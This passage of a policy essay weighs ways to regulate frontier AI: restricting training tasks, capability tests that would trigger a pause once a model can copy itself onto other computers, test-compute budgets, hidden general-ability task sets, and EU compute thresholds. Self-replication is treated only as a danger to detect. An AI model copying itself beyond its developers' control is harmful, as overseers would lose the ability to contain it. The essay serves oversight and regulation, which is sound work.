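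A rule about training tasks comes closer to what Millidge wants. A developer could train a model on tax questions for as long as it liked, but not on exercises in AI research or network attacks. To enforce this, inspectors would need access to the training material and a way to classify it. If they wrongly approved only 1% of a company's 100,000 exercises, 1,000 forbidden exercises could get through. Even if the company followed the rule, its model might still learn a dangerous skill from permitted exercises, as Anthropic believes happened with Claude's hacking.

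Testing the finished model avoids this problem, because it doesn't matter how the model acquired an ability. For example, a pause might begin when a model can do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers, with 80% reliability on each. Under that rule, a developer could make any efficiency gain as long as the model stayed below that level.

The reliability requirement makes such a test sensitive to chance. If a model must succeed in at least eight of ten attempts at a step, one with a true success rate of 75% would pass about 53% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% would fail about 18% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors, but the rule would still sometimes stop developers who had only made existing skills more reliable. Stopping them may be right for dangerous tasks with many steps.

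A regulator would also have to decide how much computing power a model may use during testing, since a test that allows few attempts is weak evidence once attempts become cheap. The rule could set this budget in dollars and require a new test after each large price cut, even if the weights hadn't changed. This would catch dangers that come from wider access, but it would also delay releases that only improve efficiency and make them more expensive.

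Tests have two further weaknesses. They usually come after training, when someone could already steal the model or use it inside the company. They may also stop being informative just when they matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

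These tests would show whether a model had become more general only if they also covered many harmless tasks the developer hadn't trained it on. A regulator could keep a secret and changing set of such tasks and limit how much the average score may rise. But models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so this limit might block a better model for doctors or teachers along with a more dangerous one. A regulator worried about particular dangers would probably do better to test for those directly.

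The European rules already use training compute to determine which models get close attention, and the code of practice then calls for companies to test those models' capabilities and propensities. A regulator could add a record of training tasks so that inspectors knew which abilities to test most carefully. A foreign company that used fraudulent accounts to copy a tested model would still be outside the system unless it offered its own model in Europe.
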